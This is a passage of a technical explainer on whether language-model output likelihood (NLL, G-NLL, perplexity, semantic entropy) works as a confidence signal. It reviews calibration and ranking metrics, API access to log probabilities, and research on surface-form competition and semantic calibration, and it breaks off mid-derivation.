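# Output likelihood as a confidence signal in language models, and its limits as a measure of robustness

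## How a language model scores a response

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and chat systems produce their answers by picking words according to those probabilities. Many researchers and engineers treat the probability of an answer, usually expressed as a negative logarithm, as a measure of the model's confidence. Researchers also use this probability to assess robustness. They alter the model's internal workings, measure how much the probability of a given response changes, and take a small change as a sign that the model's behaviour is robust. Both uses rely on the same calculation, which needs only quantities that the model already computes.

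### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current models, an attention step brings information from earlier positions to each token position, and a small network transforms the result. The layer adds what it computed to the vector it received and passes on the sum.

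The vector at a given layer and token position is called a *hidden state*. A model with 30 layers that reads a 100-token prompt computes about 3,000 of them. Without changing the prompt, a researcher can change these vectors while the model runs, or change the weights, which are the numbers set during training that define what each layer computes.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives every token a *logit*, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

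pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the prompt asks where the Australian parliament meets, and the response so far is "In". To keep the sum short, assume the next token has only three candidates, with logits of 3.0 for "Canberra", 1.2 for "Sydney" and 0.5 for "the". Their probabilities are 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07.

To write a response, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks an end token. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt yields the same response, apart from small numerical differences between runs. *Sampling* draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Users can adjust these probabilities with a *temperature*, a number by which the system divides all logits before the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "Canberra" from 0.80 to 0.97, and a temperature of 2 lowers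 it to 0.59. Comparing probabilities across experiments therefore requires knowing whether they come from before or after this adjustment.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The best continuation of A has probability 0.5, and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A, so its response has a probability of at most 0.30, but the best response starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

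### Likelihood, NLL and perplexity

The *sequence likelihood* of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each of them conditional on the prompt and on the response tokens before it. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Multiplying many small probabilities quickly gives a number too small for a computer to handle, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the sequence likelihood, measured in nats. A response the model was certain to produce has an NLL of 0, and less likely responses have higher values.

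If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the three tokens of the response "In Canberra.", the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The NLL is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.693 = 1.02 nats. The full stop contributes about two thirds of the NLL because the model assigned a probability of one half to continuing the sentence.

Each additional token increases the NLL or leaves it unchanged, so long responses tend to have high values regardless of quality. One way to correct for this is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the *length-normalised NLL*. For the example, this is 1.02 / 3 = 0.34 nats per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that figure, here 1.41, which means that the model was on average as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing evenly among 1.41 tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token in the response a probability of 1.

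Implementations can differ in whether they include the probability that the model stops after the full stop. The probability that a response begins with these three tokens is 0.36. If the probability of stopping is 0.95, the likelihood of the complete response is 0.34. A study can use either number, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) use the NLL in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, but call it "maximum sequence probability". The name is a little misleading because they generated responses at a temperature of 0.7, so the response they scored was not necessarily the most probable one.

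### Scoring a fixed response

Scoring a response that the model has just generated takes almost no extra computation, since the system already computed each token's probability in order to pick the token. A model can also score text that it did not write. The researcher feeds it the prompt followed by the chosen response and, at each position, reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next, even if the model would have picked a different one. Because the whole text is known in advance, a transformer can do this in a single pass.

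A model can also score a fixed response that greedy decoding would never produce, such as "In Sydney." in the example above. If the probabilities are 0.9 for "In", 0.13 for "Sydney" and 0.5 for the full stop, the likelihood is 0.0585 and the NLL is 2.84 nats. The full stop is no less probable than it was after "Canberra", because its probability is conditional on the preceding text, including the wrong city. One unlikely token can account for most of a fixed response's NLL even when the tokens after it have ordinary probabilities.

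To measure robustness, a researcher scores a *reference response*, usually one the original model generated, then alters the model's hidden states or weights and scores the same text again. If the researcher instead scored a new response from the altered model, the two negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) would be for different texts, and their difference would be hard to interpret. For example, a badly damaged model that repeats one word with near certainty would have a very low NLL on its own output.

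A response's score also depends on the model's stage of training. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text, by adjusting its weights to lower the NLL of each next token across a very large collection of documents. They then turn it into a *post-trained model* by training it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason at length before answering. The two models can assign very different probabilities to the same words. After a question, for example, a base model may give a fair share of its probability to a list of further questions, because documents contain such lists, whereas post-training shifts probability towards answers. Post-trained models are also trained with special markers around the user's message, and leaving these out when scoring a fixed response changes the score.

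### Calibration and ranking

Whether a score works as a measure of *confidence*, meaning a number that says how probable it is that the answer is right, is an empirical matter, and researchers test two properties separately. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. If a model's scores are calibrated, then of all the answers that score 0.7, 70% are right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

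ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here n is the total number of answers and nₖ is the number in bin k. Within that bin, accₖ is the share of answers that are correct and confₖ is the average score of all the answers. A result of zero is perfect.

The other property is ranking, measured by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

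Scores can have a perfect AUROC and still have a high ECE. If two right answers score 0.99 and 0.97, and two wrong answers score 0.95 and 0.93, the AUROC is 1 because each right answer scores higher than each wrong one. But all four fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where the average score is 0.96 and only half the answers are right, so the ECE is 0.46. A user could rely on these scores to choose which half of the answers to send to a human checker, but would be badly misled by taking 0.95 to mean "almost certainly right". The reverse is also possible. If every answer scores 0.5 and half are right, the ECE is 0, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

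AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all, or applying any other function that preserves their order, leaves it unchanged but can change the ECE a great deal. This matters particularly for the NLL, which has a minimum of zero and no maximum, because its ECE can't be calculated until it is converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Hobelsberger and colleagues converted NLL to a score between 0 and 1 for Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta with public weights. They capped NLL values at the 98th percentile of each question set, then gave the lowest NLL a score of 1 and the cap a score of 0. On 500 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the model was right 61% of the time. The scores ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but the ECE was 0.15. The average score was 65%, only four points above the accuracy, so scores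 that were too high in some bins must have largely offset scores that were too low in others. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the average score was 59% against an accuracy of 79%, with an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.67.

These ECE figures reflect the choice of scale as well as the model, because the conversion gives the most likely answer in the set a score of 1 and the least likely 2% a score of 0, regardless of how many are correct. The scale affects the AUROC figures much less, since the conversion keeps the answers in the same order except for ties among the least likely 2%.

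A much larger model shows a similar split between AUROC and ECE. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity-based score on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On 1,000 questions from PopQA, another factual question set, AUROC was 0.81 and ECE was 0.32. On SimpleQA, a harder set, AUROC was 0.71 and ECE was 0.69. Theyounted responses such as "I don't know" as zero-confidence answers when computing AUROC but excluded them from ECE, so the two figures don't cover quite the same responses.

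### Which models return token probabilities

The access a researcher needs depends on the measurement. Computing the NLL of a generated response requires only the log probability (*logprob*) of each chosen token. Scoring a fixed response requires the log probabilities of text the researcher supplies. Altering hidden states or weights requires running the model itself on hardware the researcher controls. Open-weight models allow all three, and Hobelsberger and colleagues cite the availability of token log probabilities as one reason they chose Llama.

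Users can reach hosted models only through a provider's programming interface (API). Tao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that commercial APIs typically withhold logits, and by the end of 2026 several leading providers no longer offered log probabilities for their newer models.

OpenAI still offers log probabilities for some of its models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs settings from any request unless its reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, which implies that they can still return log probabilities with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer it. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, does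 not say whether they support log probabilities.

Even where a provider allows requests for log probabilities, they may not work reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They obtained log probabilities for the chosen token, but on several of the models, requesting two or more alternatives at each position caused a server error.

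Google removed log probabilities fairly soon after introducing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had previously worked, now failed with a message that the model did not support the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. A reply said that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. The reply had no official label and covers only the 3.X series.

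xAI's *Chat Completions* reference rules them out for grok-4.20 and every newer model. The API ignores the request without raising an error, so a program written for an older model will keep running and simply receive no values. Anthropic's Claude models behave the same way when developers reach them through software written for OpenAI's API: Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the logprobs request as ignored and the corresponding field in the response as always empty. That page covers the compatibility layer and not Anthropic's own API.

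When a model reasons before answering, the likelihood of its answer depends on that reasoning. In xAI's sample exchange, the model is asked what 101 times 3 is and generates 94 reasoning tokens before a nine-token answer. Log probabilities for the nine visible tokens would give the likelihood of the answer after that particular reasoning. A model that has just worked out "303" will repeat it with near certainty, so this likelihood can be much higher than the likelihood of the answer given the question alone, which is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced.

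Log probabilities for generated tokens do not give a direct way to score a fixed response. If an API lets users supply the opening of a response, a researcher could feed in the fixed text one token at a time and look up each next token among the alternatives returned. But for xAI's older models, the list has at most eight alternatives per position. Tokens outside the list have no reported log probability, and a fixed response is most likely to contain such tokens when the model assigns it a low probability.

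## Why likelihood is read as confidence

The usual argument for reading likelihood as confidence begins with training, which favours probabilities that match the frequencies in the training text. A model whose probabilities match these frequencies spreads probability over many answers when the text gave it no basis for choosing one. So when even its most likely answer has a low probability, that answer is probably wrong. Each step rests on assumptions, most importantly that the training text is mostly right.

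### From training to confidence

A base model's training loss is its average NLL on the training text, also known as cross-entropy. Suppose that 70% of the documents that answer some question name one city and 30% name another. A model that gives the more common answer a probability of q and the other 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q) on the answer. The loss is 0.69 nats at q = 0.5 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7, the same as the share of documents that give that answer.

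Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about whole responses. Take the set A of all responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let p(A) be the share of training text that falls in this set, and m(A) the share of the model's own output that does. If we multiply the probability of every response in A by a factor s and rescale so that everything sums to 1 again, the loss becomes

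L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 − m(A) + s·m(A))

The slope of this curve at s = 1 is m(A) − p(A). If 50% of the model's output falls in the set but only 40% of the training text does, the slope is 0.1, so slightly shrinking the probabilities the model assigns to the set would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should have made it by the end of training, so the two shares should be about equal.

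This is a weak form of calibration. It holds at a single threshold, and a model that gave every possible response the same probability would also satisfy it. It also depends on cross-entropy still being the objective. Base models are often well calibrated, but reinforcement learning during post-training optimizes a different objective and can undo that calibration.

The argument for reading likelihood as confidence is weaker for long responses. In training, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates, it predicts each token from tokens it picked itself, so small errors accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the effect in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. It compared the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token of the models' own generations with that of human text, which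 should be equal in a calibrated model. Over generations of up to 1,024 tokens, the NLL of generated text rose above that of human text, and the gap widened with length. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models on encyclopaedia articles and stories, but it shrank faster with model size on code. At the rate the paper's theory predicts for stories, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Instruction tuning lowered the NLL of generated text, and in the largest models it fell below that of human text.

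Birthdays illustrate why a model would spread its probability when it lacks the answer. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no pattern in the text favours one date over another. Giving each of 365 dates the same probability results in an average loss of 5.90 nats, while putting half the probability on one date and dividing the rest evenly results in 6.57. A model that has learned to keep its loss low on such facts should therefore spread its probability widely.

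Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer probably had a low likelihood, but a reader could not tell this from the text. Kalai and colleagues also link the error rate to the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should give false answers on at least 20% of them, because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. Gaps in the training text cause both the errors and the low likelihoods here, so a low likelihood can warn of an error. This warning is less reliable when the training text contains a misleading pattern, because the model can then assign a high likelihood to a wrong answer.

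The last step, inferring a likely error from a low probability, depends on the truth of the training text. If a model matches its training distribution perfectly, a probability of 0.9 means that 90% of comparable text gives that answer. If 90% of that text repeats a misconception, the model assigns the misconception a probability of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text in their proofs and list errors in the training data as a separate cause of false output.

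Scattered errors do less damage than consistent ones. If 40% of documents give the right answer and the other 60% are divided evenly among twelve wrong answers, each wrong answer has a share of 5%. The right answer is still the most likely one, and its probability of 0.4 is, if anything, too low. If the same 60% all gave one wrong answer, that answer would be the most likely.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this difference by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the right solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the right solution half of their combined probability.

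With random errors, the share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference for the right solution. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 44% and 49% at every size, and most of the shortfall below 50% was due to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, for which the share was 56% in the 86-million-parameter model. These models are tiny, and the percentages may not carry over to large ones, but the results give little reason to expect training alone to filter out errors that agree with one another.

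### Scoring rules and the most likely response

The argument so far does not establish which likelihood to use. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives the strongest formal answer. It uses the theory of proper scoring rules to derive the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the model's most likely response as a measure of uncertainty.

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster can expect the lowest penalty by reporting the true probabilities. The logarithmic score, which is the NLL of the outcome, is proper, as the example of the two cities shows. The *zero-one score* is also proper. It is 0 if the forecast rated the actual outcome most likely and 1 otherwise. It is cruder than the logarithmic score because it depends only on which outcome the forecast rated most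 likely, not on the probability assigned to it. If the true split is 70 to 30, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 for the more common outcome both have an expected penalty of 0.3.

To turn a scoring rule into a measure of uncertainty, Aichberger and colleagues draw a response y from the model in use, p, and score it under the "true" model of the text. Nobody has the true model, so they average over all models q that could have produced the training data, weighted by how plausible each one is. The expected penalty then splits into two parts:

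E[S(q, y)] = E[S(p, y)] + E[S(q, y) − S(p, y)]

The term E[S(p, y)] measures how widely the model in use spreads probability over possible responses. The difference term measures how much its probabilities differ from those of other plausible models. Calculating the difference term would mean averaging over every plausible setting of billions of weights, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it, as most earlier work does.

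This omission is substantial. If a model gives 0.99 to an answer that other plausible models would not choose, the retained term is close to zero and the omitted term is close to 1. Even the full sum only compares the model with other models trained on the same text, and that text may be wrong. The paper notes that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer, particularly when the training data are consistent but inaccurate.

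With the logarithmic score, the remaining term is the *entropy* of the model's responses, which is their average NLL. Estimating it requires sampling many responses. Semantic entropy, a widely used variant, groups the samples by meaning first. With the zero-one score, the calculation is much simpler. A response drawn from the model matches its most likely response y* with probability p(y*), so the expected penalty is

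1 − p(y*)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the most likely response, −ln p(y*), ranks questions in the same order as the expected zero-one penalty, 1 − p(y*). If a model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected zero-one penalty is 0.4, the NLL of the most likely response is 0.51 nats and the entropy is 0.90 nats.

Finding y* exactly is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses. Aichberger and colleagues therefore use greedy decoding and call the result *G-NLL*:

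G-NLL = −Σₜ ln max p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here the maximum is over all tokens at each position. G-NLL can never be lower than the minimum NLL it approximates. In the earlier example, where greedy decoding found a response with a probability of 0.30 and missed one with 0.36, G-NLL would be 1.20 nats and the true minimum 1.02. The G-NLL paper checks how much this matters by simulating thousands of small distributions, with 20 tokens and four positions, for which the exact values can be computed. G-NLL was usually close to the true minimum, while estimates of the entropy varied widely even with multiple samples.

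They also prove bounds on how many samples are needed to find a response close to the most likely one and to estimate entropy. If responses within 1 nat of the most likely one make up 30% of the model's output, ten random samples are enough for a 95% chance of including one. For an entropy estimate within 1 nat at the same confidence, the corresponding bound is 738 samples if log probabilities range over 20 nats. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and the entropy estimate will often need far fewer samples. It is still plausible that estimating entropy takes more samples than finding a likely response, because entropy depends on rare responses that samples tend to miss.

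The derivation does not extend to a response picked at random. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers to an easy question, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three answers to a hard one. The NLL of the most likely answer is 0.11 for the easy question and 0.92 for the hard one, so the easy question correctly gets the lower score. But one time in ten, a random sample for the easy question will have an NLL of 2.30, which is higher than that of any answer to the hard question. The NLL of a sampled response depends both on how spread out the model's probabilities are and on which answer happens to be drawn.

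Aichberger and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA by changing only how they generated the response they scored. Greedy decoding gave a clearly higher AUROC than random sampling. Beam search, which gets closer to the most likely response by keeping several candidates at each step, improved the AUROC only slightly more. The derivation applies only to the response the model rates most likely, so it does not generally cover the sampled responses that Hobelsberger and colleagues scored or responses that a researcher supplies.

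### How well G-NLL ranks answers

The main experiment used six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which is not a transformer. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP (primary-school maths problems) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google). Each model answered each question twice, once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence. The researchers graded the short answers both by word overlap with a reference answer and by asking Llama 3.1 70B to judge them. They graded the full sentences only with the Llama judge.

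G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best of five competing methods reached 0.707, although each of them used ten sampled responses per question and a temperature tuned on separate data. That method was discrete semantic entropy, which ignores likelihoods and looks only at how many of the sampled answers agree in meaning. Averaging over the six models shows how much depends on the type of answer and the grading:

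| Answers and grading | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase, word overlap | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Short phrase, model as judge | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Full sentence, model as judge | 0.62 | 0.61 |

On full sentences, the AUROC of G-NLL ranged from 0.56 to 0.65 across the models. On NQ-Open alone it was between 0.51 and 0.59, which is little better than guessing. A full sentence contains many tokens that have nothing to do with the fact in question, and each of them adds to the NLL. Dividing the NLL by length lowered the AUROC on full sentences to between 0.53 and 0.58. The paper's explanation is that most tokens in a response are highly probable, so averaging dilutes the few improbable ones that carry the information about errors.

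G-NLL was the best method in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading. The five exceptions included all three combinations with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, the model in the study closest to a deployed chat system. G-NLL's advantage over sampling is therefore mostly that it takes less compute, since a single greedy response does about as well as ten sampled ones.

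The figure of 0.83 for short answers is probably too high. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that short answers tend to have a low NLL and to score well on word overlap, whether or not they are true. This shared bias can raise the AUROC of a likelihood score. When they compared seven ways of grading, answer length used as a confidence score was competitive under several word-overlap measures but came last under model judges. Model judges also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. The figure of 0.72 is therefore safer, although the judge in this case was a version of the largest model tested.

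Three of the researchers behind this line of work later helped show how much the choice of grading method matters. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 methods on question answering, averaging over several judges and prompts. G-NLL was among the top three in 37.5% of cases, compared with 56% for a length-normalised form of semantic entropy and 31% for answer length alone. Choosing the most favourable grading method would have raised G-NLL's figure to 69%. No method was best on every type of task. G-NLL did well on longer outputs when the task was writing code, so length alone does not explain its poor results on full sentences.

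### What the signal represents

An AUROC above 0.5 shows that a score helps find errors, but not why it does. The score could reflect the strength of the evidence behind an answer, or a loose preference that happens to correlate with being right. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with a method from neuroscience.

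The study examined choices between two answers, using the difference between the answers' logits. This difference is closely related to the negative log-likelihood (NLL). If the two answers are the only candidates, a difference of 2 gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.88 and an NLL of 0.13, and a larger difference always means a lower NLL.

In the neuroscientists' model, an ideal observer sees only d = Δ + ε, where Δ is the strength of the evidence for one answer over the other and ε is noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and its size determines *statistical decision confidence*, the probability that the choice is correct given d. If the logit difference behaves like d, both it and the proportion of choices for the favoured answer should rise steadily with the evidence. Among equally difficult cases, answers with a larger logit difference should be right more often.

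The strictest prediction is that as the evidence gets stronger, the size of d should grow on correct choices and shrink on errors. With noise that has a standard deviation of 1, raising Δ from 0.5 to 2 raises the average size of d on correct choices from 1.01 to 2.06 and lowers it on errors from 0.64 to 0.37. When the evidence is strong, noise that causes an error usually pushes d only slightly past zero, so these errors should come with low confidence. Plotted against the strength of the evidence, the two lines diverge in a pattern called a folded X. A score can be well calibrated without showing this pattern.

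Kumaran and colleagues showed models pairs of noise patches that differed in contrast, pairs of circles that differed in size, and shapes between a square and a circle. A model computes the same logits each time it processes the same image, so they created the equivalent of noise by varying irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open-weight model that accepts images, showed all the predicted patterns on all three tasks. The results were similar for two Gemma models and, on the contrast task, for Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model. However, Gemma 3's logit difference on errors stayed flat on the contrast task instead of falling as predicted. The researchers excluded Gemma 4's results on circle size because its accuracy was near chance.

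Once Gemini had written out its answer, its logits saturated and were no longer informative. Its reasoning therefore had to be cut off at 90% of its length, and the model asked for an answer at that point.

The patterns also appeared when Qwen had to say which of two cities had the larger population, a task that depends on memory. Its accuracy was 62%, and the AUROC of the logit difference was only 0.59. Evidently, a signal can have the structure of decision confidence and still predict correctness poorly if the evidence behind it is noisy enough.

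In another experiment, Qwen judged the contrast of two patches, then chose whether to submit its answer or abstain. It was told to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being right, and it abstained 88% of the time. The logit difference predicted these decisions better than the difficulty of the image did. Qwen ranked its answers very well, with an accuracy of 99.95% on the ones it submitted and 92.2% overall. But it was poorly calibrated and applied a far stricter standard than 60%, since 91% of the answers it withheld were also right.

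The full pattern did not appear in a more complex visual reasoning task. The researchers gave Qwen and Gemini blurred images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, with questions such as whether two groups of objects were equal in number. At a given level of blur, a larger logit difference still went with higher accuracy. On errors, however, the difference stayed flat or rose slightly as the images became clearer, whereas the theory predicts that it should fall. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as a refutation, because blur removes information without favouring either answer and so does not define the evidence Δ that the prediction requires. This is a fair point, but it also means the theory has not yet been tested on most of what people ask language models to do, including open-ended questions with answers many tokens long.

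Even on the simple tasks, the results don't show whether the logit difference reflects the probability of being correct or only the strength of the evidence, regardless of its reliability. Telling these apart would require varying strength and reliability separately, which the experiments did not do. If the logit difference reflects only strength, the same value means a lower chance of being correct when the evidence is less reliable, so a cut-off chosen on clear images would let through more errors on poor ones.

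## The probability of a wording and the probability of a meaning

The NLL scores a string of tokens, but people who ask about a model's confidence usually want the probability of a claim. Most claims have several possible wordings, and the model divides the claim's probability among them. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.15 to each of five wordings of the right answer and 0.25 to the only wording of a wrong answer. The most likely string is then the wrong answer, with an NLL of 1.39 nats, compared with 1.90 for each right wording. But a response sampled from this model is right 75% of the time (5 × 0.15 = 0.75).

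The string probability equals the probability of the claim for the wrong answer, which has a single wording, but is only one fifth of it for the right answer. Any score based on one string has this weakness, including G-NLL, the NLL of the greedy response. The problem also affects refusals, which can be worded in many ways.

### Surface-form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition* while studying multiple-choice tests. A common way to run such a test was to count the option with the highest probability after the question as the model's choice. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model assigns much of the probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is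 a rare phrase, so it can have a lower probability than "puddle".

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic opening such as "the answer is:":

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic opening)

A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. Scoring answers this way raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. On the easier part of ARC, another science test, accuracy fell from 74% to 63%. The score measures how much the question raises the probability of a phrase. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability of the claim and cannot be used directly as a confidence.

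Competition between wordings does not always change which option wins. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the winner cannot change if all the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. With options at 0.55 and 0.30, only 0.15 is left for everything else, so the second option could reach 0.45 at most. In the example with five wordings, a list of one right wording and the wrong answer would have a gap of 0.10 and leave 0.60 outside the list, so the winner could change.

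### Semantic entropy

For free-form answers there is no list of options, and the natural remedy is to add up the wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group all responses that say the same thing into a *semantic class* c. The probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all responses s in c

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of these class probabilities:

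SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), over all classes c

If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats whether or not the answers are grouped by meaning. If the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the entropy over strings is still 0.94 nats, but the semantic entropy, which counts the first two as one answer, is only 0.33 nats.

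Nobody can list every possible response, so Kuhn and colleagues sample some and group the equivalent ones. Two responses count as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question, which they test with a small language model trained on logical implication. When they checked 300 responses by hand, the model's classifications were correct 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

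In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, sampling ten sentence-length answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Discrete semantic entropy, which needs no token probabilities, performed about as well, so the method also works with hosted models that do not return them.

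Even so, the discrete variant did no better than G-NLL in tests by Aichberger and colleagues. Grouping gives a number that refers to the claim, but it does not necessarily rank answers better.

The result also depends on which answers the method treats as having the same meaning. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate classes and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

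Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between samples. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant in one sample and a wrong one in the next, which raises the entropy. But if it has learned a misconception and repeats it in every sample, the entropy is zero.

### Why base models might be calibrated over meanings

The evidence so far concerns ranking. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied calibration. They found that base models are often well calibrated over semantic classes, and offered an explanation.

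They define a function B that assigns every response z to a question x to a class. The probability of class k is

πₓ(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with Bₓ(z) = k

The *semantic confidence* is the probability of the most likely class, k*. The model is calibrated over classes if, for every level of confidence c,

Pr( k* is the right class | πₓ(k*) = c ) = c

The model in the opening example has a semantic confidence of 0.75. To be calibrated, its most common answer must be right on three quarters of all the questions where its top class has that probability. A user may receive a response other than the most common answer, and this measure of calibration does not apply to that response.

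Nothing in pretraining mentions classes of meaning, because the loss is computed token by token. The explanation is that a model miscalibrated over meanings would have an easy way to lower that loss. Suppose that on all questions where a model's confidence is 0.70, its top class is right only 60% of the time. Applying the reweighting of Kalai and colleagues to the top class, with the same factor s for every wording in it, changes the average loss on these questions by

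−0.6 ln s + ln(0.3 + 0.7s)

This is lowest at s = 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.60 and saves 0.023 nats per question. The wordings within the class keep their relative probabilities. s can differ from one level of confidence to another, unlike in the argument of Kalai and colleagues.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over classes if and only if no reweighting of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss. Both results hold for any way of grouping responses, including groupings unrelated to meaning.

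They then assume that pretraining has already made every improvement of this kind that the model could easily learn. An earlier theorem about slightly larger and smaller networks partly supports this. The assumption is weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model, but it has to hold for each type of question separately, not just on average over the training text.

What remains is to say when a reweighting is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to start applying the factor s at the first token, before the answer is visible. Let g be the probability that the response will end up in the top class, given the tokens so far and the candidate for the next one. The adjusted probability of that candidate is proportional to

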